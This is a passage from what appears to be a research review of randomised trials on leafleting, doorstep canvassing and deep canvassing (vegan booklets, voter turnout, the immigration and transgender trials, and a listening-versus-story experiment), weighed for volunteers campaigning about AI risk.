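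In spring 2018 Vegan Outreach ran another trial on college campuses, this time with a comparison group. Norris and Hannan report that its staff handed out 28,000 booklets at dozens of colleges and 5,838 control cards at ten others. Recipients could earn $5 for completing a survey about their diet and $10 for completing another about a month later. Norris and Hannan counted "single week vegans", people who said they ate each kind of animal product less than once a week or never. Among the 400 booklet readers who completed both surveys, the number rose by 14, or 3.5% of the group. Among the 372 people who received a control card and completed both surveys, it rose by 8, or about 2.1% of the group.

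Without the control group, Vegan Outreach would have credited its booklets with one new single-week vegan for every 29 readers. Subtracting the people who changed without a booklet gives one for every 74, which Norris and Hannan point out is almost the same as the 2016 figure. But even if the booklets had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large between the groups in about one study in three, so the match with the 2016 figure may be a coincidence.

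The two groups also weren't comparable. Only 1.4% of booklet recipients completed both surveys, compared with 6.4% of card recipients. People who responded to the invitation on a vegan booklet were probably more interested in the subject than people who responded to a card. Vegan Outreach also turned away 59 people who said they hadn't read their booklet, which it now thinks may have been a mistake. Counting them as people who didn't change brings the figure to one in 111. Norris and Hannan get one in 118 because they rounded before dividing.

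Nobody knows what happened to the 98.6% who did not complete the surveys. If the booklets affected them as much as they affected the 400 readers, Vegan Outreach created about 380 single-week vegans. If the booklets had no effect on them, it created about five. As further evidence, Norris and Hannan say that leafleters who check the bins near a campus don't usually find an enormous number of booklets.

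The study cost $20,376. Norris and Hannan calculated that another round at a similar price still wouldn't produce a significant result, and decided instead to count sign-ups for a ten-week email course advertised on the back of the booklet. Counting sign-ups is cheaper and more reliable than asking people what they ate, but it measures recruitment and again lacks a comparison group.

### What 685 students bought

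The best trial of a leaflet avoids most of these problems because the researchers hardly needed to question participants. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) used records from an American college where students paid for meals by swiping an ID card and cashiers recorded whether each main dish was beef, poultry, fish or vegetarian. The records covered about 200,000 meals over four consecutive semesters, or almost 300 for each student in the trial.

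In the spring and autumn of 2019, the researchers stood in busy parts of the campus and invited students to take part in a study involving a pamphlet, an online survey and a chance to win a gift card. They did not mention meat or animal welfare. The 685 students who signed the consent form were randomly assigned, using their student IDs, to receive one of two pamphlets. One was Vegan Outreach's *Compassionate Choices*, which describes factory farms and asks people to stop eating animals. The other, a placebo, was about puppy mills and did not mention food. Because of the placebo, both groups met a researcher in the same way and felt equally that they were in a study, so the main difference between them was what they read.

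Haile and colleagues then used a method called difference in differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (leaflet group after − leaflet group before) − (placebo group after − placebo group before)

For example, if meat fell from 56% to 53% of meals in the leaflet group and from 56% to 54% in the placebo group, the leaflet's effect would be a reduction of 1 percentage point. The other 2 points would be due to something that affected both groups, such as a change in the menu. The actual analysis also adjusted for each student's habits and for the date and hour of each meal.

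About 56% of the meals contained meat. Haile and colleagues estimated that the vegan pamphlet reduced this share by 0.3 percentage points over the whole period (95% confidence interval from a 1.9-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase). The estimated reduction was 1 point in the semester when students received the pamphlet (95% confidence interval from a 2.6-point reduction to a 0.6-point increase) and almost exactly zero in later semesters. The overall effect was not statistically significant in any period.

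If one student in fifty stopped eating meat, as claimed in 2013, and those students had previously eaten an average amount, meat consumption would fall by about 1.1 points. The trial by Haile and colleagues cannot rule that out. But according to *Farm Sanctuary's Leafleting Research*, the charities also claimed that 1 student in 14 had significantly reduced their consumption of animal products. If those students halved the meat they ate, consumption would fall by another 2 points. The trial can rule out a total fall of 3.1 points, so it contradicts the two claims taken together, but a very small number of students could have stopped eating meat without the trial detecting it.

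Recorded purchases are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on students remembering what they ate three months ago or answering truthfully when they might want to please a researcher. The records also covered practically everyone in the trial, whereas only 49% of the students answered the survey a month after receiving the pamphlet, and those who ate less meat were more likely to answer. People's descriptions of themselves in the survey could also differ from what they ate. Students who called themselves vegetarian bought meat or fish in about 17.5% of their meals, though some of those meals may have been for friends.

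The records exclude weekends, breakfasts, Friday evenings and anything students ate off campus. The placebo was also about cruelty to animals, so if it made a few students think about where their food came from, the comparison would understate the effect of the vegan pamphlet. On the other hand, these students had signed a form and were expecting a survey, which probably made them read more attentively than someone who takes a leaflet on the way to class. Haile and colleagues therefore think that ordinary leafleting may have a smaller effect than they measured.

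### Effects that lasted less than a semester

Haile and colleagues did find some effects when they divided the students into groups. In the semester of the intervention, men's purchases of poultry and fish fell by 2.4 percentage points, and their purchases of vegetarian meals rose by about as much. Women's purchases of beef fell by about 1.5 points, but they appear to have replaced it with poultry and fish, so their total meat consumption did not fall. Advocates might not welcome the change among women, since one Vegan Outreach booklet argues that eating fewer chickens helps the most animals.

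The researchers planned to analyse men and women separately before they saw the data, which makes these results more credible than if they had looked for them afterwards. They still don't trust the results. In an earlier study of a classroom lecture, women had responded almost twice as strongly as men, and the researchers had no good explanation for the new pattern. The timing was also odd, because neither effect was significant in the first month after students read the pamphlet, both were in the second, and both had disappeared after that.

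They are even more doubtful about the groups they formed from survey answers. Students who called themselves vegetarian almost stopped buying poultry and fish in the first month. Those who said they had thought more about farm animals after reading the pamphlet, or who were willing to make big changes to their lives, bought less meat in the second. But the researchers had tested 17 such characteristics over three periods, making 51 tests for meat alone. Even if the pamphlet did nothing, two or three of the 51 would be expected to look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the results remained significant. Students also answered these questions after reading the pamphlet, so the pamphlet itself could have affected who said they had thought more about animals.

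One of these fragile results conflicts with what happened at the Harvard event on AI risk, where the people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most. Students who said the pamphlet had taught them about the treatment of farm animals did not change what they bought. Those who did not say this cut their meat purchases by 3.6 percentage points in the first month, and the researchers had seen the same pattern after the lecture. Both findings could be right, since new information may change a newcomer's opinion in an evening, while someone who has known about a problem for years may need only a reminder to act on it. Neither finding is strong enough for volunteers to rely on when choosing whom to approach.

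### The case for cheap leaflets

Haile and colleagues do not conclude that leafleting is a waste of time. A copy of *Compassionate Choices* costs 7 cents, and a volunteer on a busy path can hand out 100 in an hour, for a total of $22 if the volunteer's time is valued at $15. If those 100 pamphlets reduced meat consumption by 1 percentage point for a month, the effect would equal two average meat-eaters going vegetarian for the month, or 60 meals without meat. That works out to 37 cents per meal, which seems a good price to anyone who thinks factory farming is a moral disaster.

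The 1-point reduction in this calculation happens to match the estimate for the first semester, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the estimate for the whole period, 0.3 points, a meal without meat would cost about $1.20. The interval also includes the possibility that pamphlets slightly increase meat-eating, which would make them counterproductive at any price. The calculation shows only that leaflets could be worthwhile with an effect too small for any trial so far to detect.

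Most of the $22 is the value of the volunteer's hour, so cheap printing helps only if the volunteer has no better use for that time. PauseAI's leaflets can also cost much more than 7 cents, at up to a dollar a page. Greig put the cost of handing out a leaflet at between 16 cents and $1.60, and compared leaflets with online advertisements, which Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated to cost about a fifth of a cent per view at the pessimistic end. A leaflet would therefore have to do at least 70 times as much good as one view of an advertisement to be the better buy. This is possible, because people see dozens of advertisements a day and are seldom handed a leaflet, but nobody has shown it.

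A better defence is that average effects may not matter much. In 1961 an animal rights group put a leaflet under the door of Ruth Harrison, who went on to write *Animal Machines*, a book about factory farming that influenced the philosopher Peter Singer. Greig also describes Joe Espinosa, who became perhaps the world's most prolific leafleter after a leaflet helped to convert him. One of Espinosa's leaflets then played a large part in bringing Jon Bockman, who later ran Animal Charity Evaluators, into the movement. If one leaflet in 100,000 reaches someone like Harrison, leafleting might be extremely valuable, but a trial of 685 students would almost certainly be too small to detect that effect.

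This defence would be just as hard to refute if leaflets were useless. Some of the people who discover a movement through a leaflet and become important in it would have heard about it anyway. In a survey that Greig cites, 8% of people who had become vegetarian or vegan listed leaflets among their three main reasons for first changing their diet, compared with 43% for documentaries and 38% for books. This is weak evidence about causes, but it suggests that leaflets play a real but fairly minor part.

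Norris and Hannan name other benefits that the trials didn't measure. A reader may pass the booklet to a friend or be more receptive the next time the subject comes up, and the leafleters get to know one another. This last benefit doesn't depend on the passers-by and may well be important for a small group, but an organiser who leaflets mainly to keep volunteers together should compare leafleting with other things the volunteers would enjoy doing.

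### Votes, opinions and other smaller requests

The animal advocacy trials are a harsh test of leafleting because giving up meat is a lot to ask. People have to resist an old habit several times a day, often in front of friends who are eating meat. An AI leaflet usually asks someone to accept a claim, support a policy or come to a meeting, so it could plausibly change a few opinions even if leaflets about meat don't change what people eat.

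Elections offer an easier test of leaflets. A leaflet that reminds people to vote asks them to do one thing, on one day, that most of them already think is right. In the United States, researchers can also check whether it worked, because official records show who voted. Greig cites a 2004 review by Donald Green and Alan Gerber, which estimated that campaigns gain one vote for every 189 leaflets they hand out, or an increase in turnout of about half a percentage point. The result was only borderline statistically significant.

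Hennessy cites a much larger effect from an earlier study by the same two political scientists, in which a non-partisan leaflet raised turnout among independents by about 7 percentage points, or one vote for every 14 leaflets. That figure covers only independents, and Haile's results show how unreliable such figures can be. The estimate of one in 189 is probably a better guide for someone leafleting a whole neighbourhood.

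Both figures measure turnout, not whether a leaflet changed which candidate anyone preferred. Changes in preference are harder to study because the ballot is secret. Researchers have to ask people how they voted, which brings back the problems of surveys, or leaflet randomly chosen districts and compare their vote totals with those of the other districts. The turnout studies are some evidence that a leaflet can get a supporter of an AI pause to email her representative, but no evidence that it can win over an opponent.

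Studies of health leaflets suggest that it is also easier to change what people say they will do than what they do. Hennessy describes a study in which a leaflet about bowel cancer screening reversed the stated intentions of about half its readers. In a randomised trial in Nicaraguan motels, researchers provided free condoms and left a health leaflet on some of the beds. The leaflet didn't increase condom use in non-commercial sex, and it reduced condom use in commercial sex. A new opinion about AI is closer to a stated intention than to a change in behaviour. It should therefore be easier to produce than a change in diet, but it is also worth less if the person never acts on it.

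More time and attention seem to help. Haile and colleagues compare their result with two studies of college classes that also used students' purchase records. After a 50-minute lecture on food, climate change and health, students reduced the share of their meals containing meat by 6.1 percentage points that semester. After a philosophy class on the ethics of eating meat, with required reading and discussion, the reduction was 6.3 points and lasted several weeks. Reading the pamphlet takes 5 to 15 minutes, and some students only skimmed it or never opened it. The comparison isn't exact, because the classes took place at other times and with other students, who were required to attend. But the lower ends of the two intervals, 2.7 and 2.6 points, are about as large as the pamphlet's biggest plausible first-semester effect.

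Experiments on voter turnout suggest the same thing. Josh Kalla, a political scientist who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Animal Charity Evaluators in 2016 that a review of hundreds of them had found larger effects when the contact was more personal. Handing someone a leaflet without speaking is one of the least personal forms of face-to-face contact.

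## Field experiments on doorstep canvassing and deep canvassing

Canvassers talk to people one at a time, usually at their doors or by phone, which gives them personal contact that leaflets lack. Canvassing gets more people to vote but seldom changes whom they vote for. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising in American elections, and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of the campaign persuaded about one voter in 800, with an upper bound of one in 175.

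Few of those experiments had measured the effect of conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, during the 2015 and 2016 elections. Its canvassers asked voters which issue was most urgent for them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. With the new studies included, a conversation in the last two months of a general election raised support by an estimated 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain this small estimate, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016.

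### When ordinary canvassing changes votes

Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers surveyed them straight away. In late August 2016, Working America's conversations in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points. The effect on those voters had vanished by election day, and the programme no longer worked when canvassers repeated it in the autumn. Television advertisements for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas also had an effect months before the vote, but it faded within a week.

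A conversation at an AI safety stall usually resembles the early contact in Ohio, because no vote on AI is approaching and few people have heard the other side's case.

The other circumstance was when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on them. This seems to have won some votes, but the researchers did not randomise the later stage, and they warn that results like these may be statistical flukes.

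Campaigns did better in elections where party labels on the ballot could not guide voters. On ballot measures, contact raised support by an average of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0). Twelve of the 23 estimates in that average come from a single study of mail, but five estimates for phone calls combined with canvassing ranged from 3 to 6 points. The estimate for primaries was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman call the effects in both kinds of election clearly significant, although their confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

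They attribute the pattern to the information voters already have. Late in a general election, most people have heard all the arguments they will remember, and they choose by party anyway. A pause in AI development is not yet associated with either major American party, so ballot measures are a better guide to canvassing for one than contests between a Democrat and a Republican.

### Five million doors in France

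One very large experiment found that short conversations changed votes in a national election. During the 2012 French presidential campaign, about 80,000 Socialist Party volunteers knocked on five million doors for François Hollande. Vincent Pons, who analysed the campaign in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), had randomised which precincts they visited. He told the American Economic Association that the conversations generally took three to five minutes. Canvassers then left the voter a leaflet or booklet about the candidate, and if nobody answered, they left something on the door.

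Pons compared official vote counts instead of survey answers. *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports that canvassing raised Hollande's vote share by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. Turnout did not change, and right-wing candidates lost about as much as Hollande gained. Pons concludes that the visits persuaded undecided voters that Hollande was a better candidate, without changing their views on policy.

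A serious weakness of this result is that the published effects come only from the 791 of 3,260 territories where canvassers kept to the random list of precincts. Those territories had about 5 million voters. When all the territories are included, J-PAL reports no significant effect on anything Pons measured. It is reasonable to leave the others out, because comparing precincts assigned to canvassing with the rest can't show much if volunteers went wherever they liked. But activists who follow instructions may also canvass well, so the estimate probably describes a well-run local campaign rather than an average one.

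J-PAL also says that the effect "largely persisted". A month later, canvassing added 0.94 points to the Socialists' share in the first round of the parliamentary elections, and in the 2014 European elections it added 0.37 points. If these figures are comparable with the presidential ones, less than a third of the gain was left after a month and about a ninth after two years. Forgetting may not explain all of the drop, because the later elections had different candidates and the Socialists did very badly in 2014. Any effect after two years is still remarkable for a conversation of a few minutes.

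The gap between France and the United States is probably partly real. Door-to-door canvassing was rare in France, where parties put little effort into recruiting and training activists, whereas American voters in a close race may be tired of campaigns. Part of the gap may also come from Pons comparing whole precincts. If people who talked to a canvasser then persuaded their neighbours, the precinct's vote count would include those extra votes, but an experiment that compared individual voters would miss them or even count them for the control group. Canvassing about AI extinction risk is closer to the French case, because hardly anyone has had a volunteer come to their door about it.

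### How a deep canvass goes

Deep canvassing began after 52% of California's voters approved a ban on gay marriage in 2008, although polls had predicted they would reject it. Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center took volunteers to the neighbourhoods that had voted most heavily for the ban and asked people why. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, the canvassers discovered over thousands of conversations that none of their ideas about persuading people worked. Telling a personal story and asking the voter for one did seem to work. When canvassers phoned voters six to nine months later, the voters remembered that the visitors had been nice and remembered their own story, but not Fleischer's.

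*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) describes a conversation of about ten minutes. The canvasser knocks unannounced and asks for the voter's view on a policy, such as legal status for people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children. The voter gives a rating, often out of ten, and describes the considerations on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answer and does not criticise it, even if it is hostile.

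The two then exchange stories. In the conversations about immigration, canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about the voter's experience. They then asked the voter to describe a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. The organisers had spent about six weeks trying out prompts on other voters. They dropped one about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers found it did less to help people understand an immigrant's position.

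Next, the canvasser asks questions that help the voter connect the story with the policy. Ideally the voter makes the connection aloud without being told what it is. For example, a voter who has just described a neighbour's kindness after they lost their job might say that a family facing deportation needs the same. The canvasser waits until after this step to correct common misconceptions and explain their own support for the policy. At the end, the canvasser returns to the opening question, usually for a second rating, and asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind and why.

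The Assembly followed one of these conversations in August 2024. Melanie Mitchell was canvassing for Down Home North Carolina, a progressive group that opposed the Republican candidate for governor, when she knocked on the door of Steven Demastus, who usually votes Republican. He immediately told her he was against the government telling women what to do. She asked whether anyone he knew had needed an abortion. Nobody had, but he talked about becoming a father at 16 and the choices he wanted for his daughters. Mitchell told him that at 19 she had become dangerously ill during a pregnancy and chosen to end it. She then described the two candidates' positions, and he said, "I'll consider your guy."

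Demastus didn't change his opinion about abortion during the conversation. If the conversation had any effect, it made the issue more salient to him by connecting it to his daughters and to an election he hadn't been following. A volunteer using this method to talk about AI would often be trying to do the same.

### Why researchers send canvassers to talk about recycling

The second rating is prone to demand effects, so the better trials survey people later, in what appears to be an unrelated study. Another problem for these trials is that most people on a canvasser's list don't come to the door. Experiments on leaflets handed out in person mostly avoid this.

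People who answer the door to canvassers may be older or more sociable than those who don't, or more likely to work from home. Researchers don't know which members of the comparison group would have answered, so they can't simply compare the people reached with that whole group. Comparing everyone assigned to the two groups is fair, but it includes people who never had a conversation, which shrinks the measured effect. If a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points and canvassers reach one in five people on their list, the average difference between the groups is 1 point.

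A placebo conversation solves this. Canvassers also visit the comparison group, identify the person in the same way, and then talk briefly about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers follow up only the people who came to the door in each group. The number of survey answers a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the effect it has to detect, so the saving is large:

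answers needed without a placebo ÷ answers needed with one = 1 ÷ (share of people reached)²

When canvassers reach one person in five, a trial without a placebo needs 1 ÷ 0.2², or 25, times as many survey answers as a trial that includes only people whom canvassers can reach. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give the example of about 80,000 answers compared with 3,200. At their example prices of $3 per attempted visit and $5 per survey, the trial without a placebo costs $520,000. With a placebo, canvassers would have to try 16,000 doors to find 3,200 people, and the trial would cost about $64,000.

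Broockman and colleagues combine the placebo with three other practices. They recruit people to an online survey before the canvassing to measure each person's starting opinion. They survey the same people online afterwards. They also average many questions into one score, so a careless answer to any one question matters less. In a typical canvassing trial that measures both short-run and long-run effects, the four practices together cut the cost from more than $1 million to about $20,000.

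However, a trial of this kind describes only people who answer surveys and open the door. This hardly matters to researchers testing whether conversations work, since canvassers can talk only to people who come to the door, but it matters a good deal to a campaign estimating how many people it will persuade per thousand doors.

### A retracted paper and the trials that followed

The first famous study of deep canvassing was retracted in 2015. Science had published the paper the year before, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, one of the two political scientists behind the turnout figures for leaflets. It claimed that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser produced a large change in attitudes that lasted at least nine months, and campaigners moved money into the method. Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students themselves,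 tried and failed to replicate the experiment and set out a series of problems with LaCour's work. Green asked for the retraction, and The Assembly describes the study as a fraud. The paper's sample and effect sizes therefore aren't evidence that deep canvassing works or that it fails.

Broockman and Kalla then ran a trial of their own in Miami, released all the data and had others verify the work. They sent a survey to 68,000 voters and randomly assigned 1,825 people to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them, or 27%. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the researchers sent follow-up surveys three days, three weeks and three months later. The Assembly reports that one person in ten changed their attitude, and that Broockman called this basically the largest effect he had seen for any political tactic.

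In 2020 they published three more trials, with organisations that had never done this kind of canvassing. The first was about unauthorised immigrants and took place in central Tennessee and two parts of California in autumn 2018. The second was about transgender people and took place in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale in 2016. For the third, canvassers phoned people in the same four areas whom nobody had reached in person. In the table, the number assigned includes the comparison groups.

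| Trial | People assigned | Reached | Average talk | Effect (d) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 1,825 | 501 (27%) | About 10 minutes | About 0.16 | 3 months |
| Three areas, immigrants | 7,870 | 2,374 (30%) | 11 minutes | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Four areas, transgender people, at the door | 8,456 | 1,858 (22%) | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Same four areas, by phone | 13,767 | 2,637 (19%) | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 1 month |

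The figure of 0.16 for Miami is approximate. It comes from doubling the 0.08 for the later doorstep conversations about transgender people, which Kalla and Broockman say were around half as effective as those in Miami.

An effect of 0.08 is small. On a 0-to-10 scale of worry with a standard deviation of 2.5, it would move the average by 0.2 points. Kalla and Broockman report that people in the placebo group strongly supported an average of 29% of the policies that would help immigrants, while people in the deep canvassing group strongly supported 33%. The share of policies that people supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which just missed statistical significance. So the conversations seem to have strengthened existing support at least as much as they created new support.

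These averages include everyone who gave their name at the door, even those who then refused to talk. In the immigration trial, about 70% of the people reached for a deep canvass completed the conversation. If the others were unaffected, the effect on those who finished was about 0.11. The lower figure is still the better one for planning, because volunteers can't choose to meet only people who will finish the conversation.

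The effect's durability is more impressive than its size. On immigration policy it was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. Much of that period fell during a midterm campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. In the transgender trials, the researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up survey, and the effect was about the same on the questions after it. By contrast, the effect of ordinary canvassing in Ohio disappeared within about ten weeks.

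A demand effect is unlikely to explain the results. The surveys covered dozens of other subjects, and none of the participants' comments suggested that they had linked the surveys to the visit. In the immigration trial, a third group heard the same arguments without the exchange of stories. Their attitudes did not measurably change, although they had just as much reason to please the canvassers.

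Whether canvassers belonged to the group under discussion made surprisingly little difference. Immigrant and non-immigrant canvassers had similar effects in the immigration trial, as did transgender and other canvassers in the second trial. The immigration conversations also worked on Republicans. Experience may matter more. The Miami organisation had done this work for years, while the later groups were beginners, and the researchers attribute the smaller effects to this difference. Another possible explanation is that first trials of a method often overestimate its effect, and later trials produce lower estimates.

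### Choosing a president by phone

Deep canvassers have also tried to win votes for a candidate in a general election, where ordinary canvassing fails. In 2020, callers, including members of Down Home, spoke with 695 voters about how friends and neighbours had looked after each other during the pandemic, and about trouble getting health care or making ends meet. The callers also gave their own reasons for supporting Joe Biden. According to The Assembly, Broockman and Kalla estimated that every 100 completed calls produced 3.1 new Biden supporters.

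That is more than five times the estimate for ordinary personal contact late in a general election, but it comes from a small trial. In a simple comparison of two groups of 695 people, a 3.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A survey before the calls would narrow that margin, perhaps by a lot, because the researchers could see who had changed their mind. The result is still a weaker basis for planning than the immigration trial.

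### Incarceration and abortion

Results on other subjects are less encouraging. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) describes a placebo-controlled field experiment on support for reducing the use of jail in the United States. Half of the deep canvassing conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and half did not mention race. A week later, both versions had clearly increased support for sending fewer people to jail. But the increase held up poorly after people saw an opposing message, and was limited after six months.

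The difference in subject may explain this. In the immigration and transgender trials, canvassers asked voters to think better of a group of people, which voters can do without weighing any downsides. A voter who has come to favour fewer people in jail can easily be reminded about crime, a concrete reason to change back. A pause in AI development also has obvious counterarguments, such as competition with China, and the people volunteers talk to will hear them.

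Broockman and colleagues used all four of their recommended practices in a door-to-door trial aimed at changing attitudes to abortion, but found no effect, even initially. They call the result a precise null, meaning that the trial could have detected a worthwhile effect. Kalla and Broockman later cited it as evidence that some stories on some topics will fail to persuade.

In Maine in 2018, Planned Parenthood canvassers listened for the moral values a voter brought up, such as fairness or protecting people from harm, and made their case in those terms. According to The Assembly, the experiment produced strong evidence that the conversations made people more willing to act, such as by writing to Congress. The results were inconclusive on whether the conversations changed views on policy or reduced the stigma of abortion.

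Most Americans have had years to make up their minds about abortion, so canvassing's failure on that issue doesn't imply that it would fail on AI. The Maine result may be more useful to AI safety groups, because many of the people they meet already agree with them but do nothing. However, the experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did.

### The closest parallels are about climate change

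When a conversation is about a group of people, voters can easily tell stories about being judged or needing help. Climate change is harder, because its worst effects are in the future and few voters have a personal memory that relates to them. Kalla and Broockman name it as a topic on which deep canvassing might not work. AI extinction risk is harder still, because conversations about climate change can at least draw on floods and heatwaves.

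Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of deep canvassing on climate change. In the best-known campaign, the group Neighbours United canvassed for renewable energy in Trail, a small smelting town in British Columbia, from 2020 to 2022. Its organisers had spent a year developing the conversation, with training from an American deep canvassing organisation and research guidance from Yale. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports that more than 40% of residents increased their support, and that in April 2022 the council voted unanimously to move the town to green energy by 2050.

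The 40% figure has no comparison group. No placebo-controlled trial of deep canvassing has found an effect close to it, and even Miami's figure was one person in ten. The council's vote is harder to dismiss, because voting for an energy target is a concrete action. But campaigners would choose to canvass in a town that is considering such a target, so the vote might have passed without them.

*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) is a closer match to what AI safety volunteers say. A consensus message tells people how widely scientists agree, and PauseAI's favourite answer to a curious passer-by also appeals to what experts are saying. Research assistants read from a script in brief doorstep conversations with 158 American residents. As its title indicates, the study found that the message shifted people's beliefs.

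The study is small. With two equal groups, 158 people are too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.45, which is more than five times the effect of deep canvassing on attitudes to immigrants. The message may have had an effect that large, because learning a fact about scientists is easier than changing an attitude. Otherwise, luck probably inflated the result, and a larger trial would find a smaller effect. Either way, people can change their beliefs about scientists without changing which policies they want.

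### Who was at the door

The people in these trials were unusually willing to take part in research. For the immigration trial, the researchers wrote to 217,600 registered voters, and 7,870 (3.6%) completed the first survey. Canvassers reached 30% of those, and 58% of the people they reached answered the last survey. The final group was somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than voters in general. When the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the estimated effects usually grew slightly, which is reassuring. But weighting by age and race can't correct for willingness to fill in a stranger's questionnaire, and people who do that may also be more willing to listen to a stranger on the doorstep.

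The canvassers were new to the method, but they had help that most volunteers lack. Their organisations spent about two months preparing for the immigration trial, with regular calls to discuss what was and wasn't working. An AI safety group could do the same, but preparing would take much longer than learning to hand out leaflets. The group would also have to write and test its own prompts, because no published trial includes a personal story that leads to AI extinction risk.

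The trials measured opinions, and Kalla and Broockman say researchers still need to find out whether the conversations affect how people vote or behave. They also don't know what would happen if both sides of a debate used the method. They expect a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to visibly change public opinion, but they add that few other tactics have shown any lasting effect.

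By the end of August 2024, Down Home's canvassers, who earned $22 an hour, had knocked on 114,000 doors and held more than 14,500 conversations, about one for every eight doors. Mitchell had knocked on more than 3,000 doors. One man had tried to run her over, some people had called the police, and on some days nobody on her list opened the door. She estimated that she had shifted the views of about 20 people in about four months of nearly full-time work.

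At Down Home's average rate, 3,000 doors would lead to about 380 conversations, so Mitchell's estimate works out to roughly one changed view for every 19 people she spoke with. That is only her impression, but it is in the same range as the Biden trial's 3 in 100. The volunteer who canvassed for Alex Bores counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, enough to match Mitchell's four-month total in a five-hour shift. However, Bores's voters were Democrats choosing between Democrats, and the volunteer had a lower standard for success.

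## Experiments on which part of a conversation persuades

A deep canvass combines stories, questions, listening and an argument in about ten minutes. A volunteer at a table may have two minutes, so it would help to know which part changes minds. Most of the doorstep trials don't show this, because they compared the whole conversation with one about an unrelated topic. In the immigration trial, arguments without the exchange of stories had no measurable effect on people's attitudes. This suggests that the stories matter, but they might work only when the canvasser also listens well.

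### A story with and without good listening

Organisers often assume that people must feel heard before they change their minds. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* describes high-quality listening as showing genuine interest in what a speaker thinks and trying to understand it. This kind of attention makes speakers feel safe, which may make them less defensive and more open-minded.

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested whether this makes people easier to persuade. The team included Broockman and Kalla, whose trials had done most to establish deep canvassing, so they had no obvious reason to want to find part of it unnecessary. Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The specific topic was whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower tuition that public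 universities charge state residents, according to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*.

The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgemental listening. This two-by-two design produces four kinds of conversation. The numbers below are invented average support scores, from 0 to 100, that follow the pattern of the results.

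| | Without high-quality listening | With high-quality listening |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 50 |
| Story | 54 | 54 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the story, which is 4 points, and comparing the columns gives the effect of listening, which is zero. The design also shows whether good listening makes a story more effective:

extra effect of the story with good listening = (54 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 0

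If organisers were right about listening, the score in the bottom right-hand corner might be 58, and the extra effect would be 4.

In the real experiment, the story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and both changes lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser, think more about the conversation and, as Hebrew University reports, feel less defensive. But it didn't make the conversation more persuasive, and the story worked just as well without it. Poor listening by the canvassers can't explain this, because participants noticed the difference in listening and reacted to it as the theory predicted.

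Santoro and colleagues describe the experiment as well powered, but a two-by-two design measures the extra effect of combining two parts less precisely than the effect of each part. With four equal groups, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.10 standard deviations for the story's effect and about 0.20 for the extra effect of adding good listening. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow both margins. Since the whole doorstep conversation about immigrants had an effect of only 0.08, listening might add something useful to a story without the experiment detecting it.

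*Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) found across several studies that high-quality listening consistently made people more open to their political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. The evidence that such listening made people more willing to talk again was inconsistent, although the combined estimate across studies was positive.

Listening may still help a volunteer keep a passer-by in the conversation, which these experiments couldn't measure. Someone who has agreed to a ten-minute video call will probably stay for the story even if the canvasser listens poorly, but a passer-by who feels lectured can leave after 20 seconds and never hear it. Volunteers who ask people what they think also learn which objection to answer. These are good reasons to listen for a minute, but weak reasons to spend most of a short conversation listening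 in the hope that this will itself change the person's mind.

### Whose story it has to be

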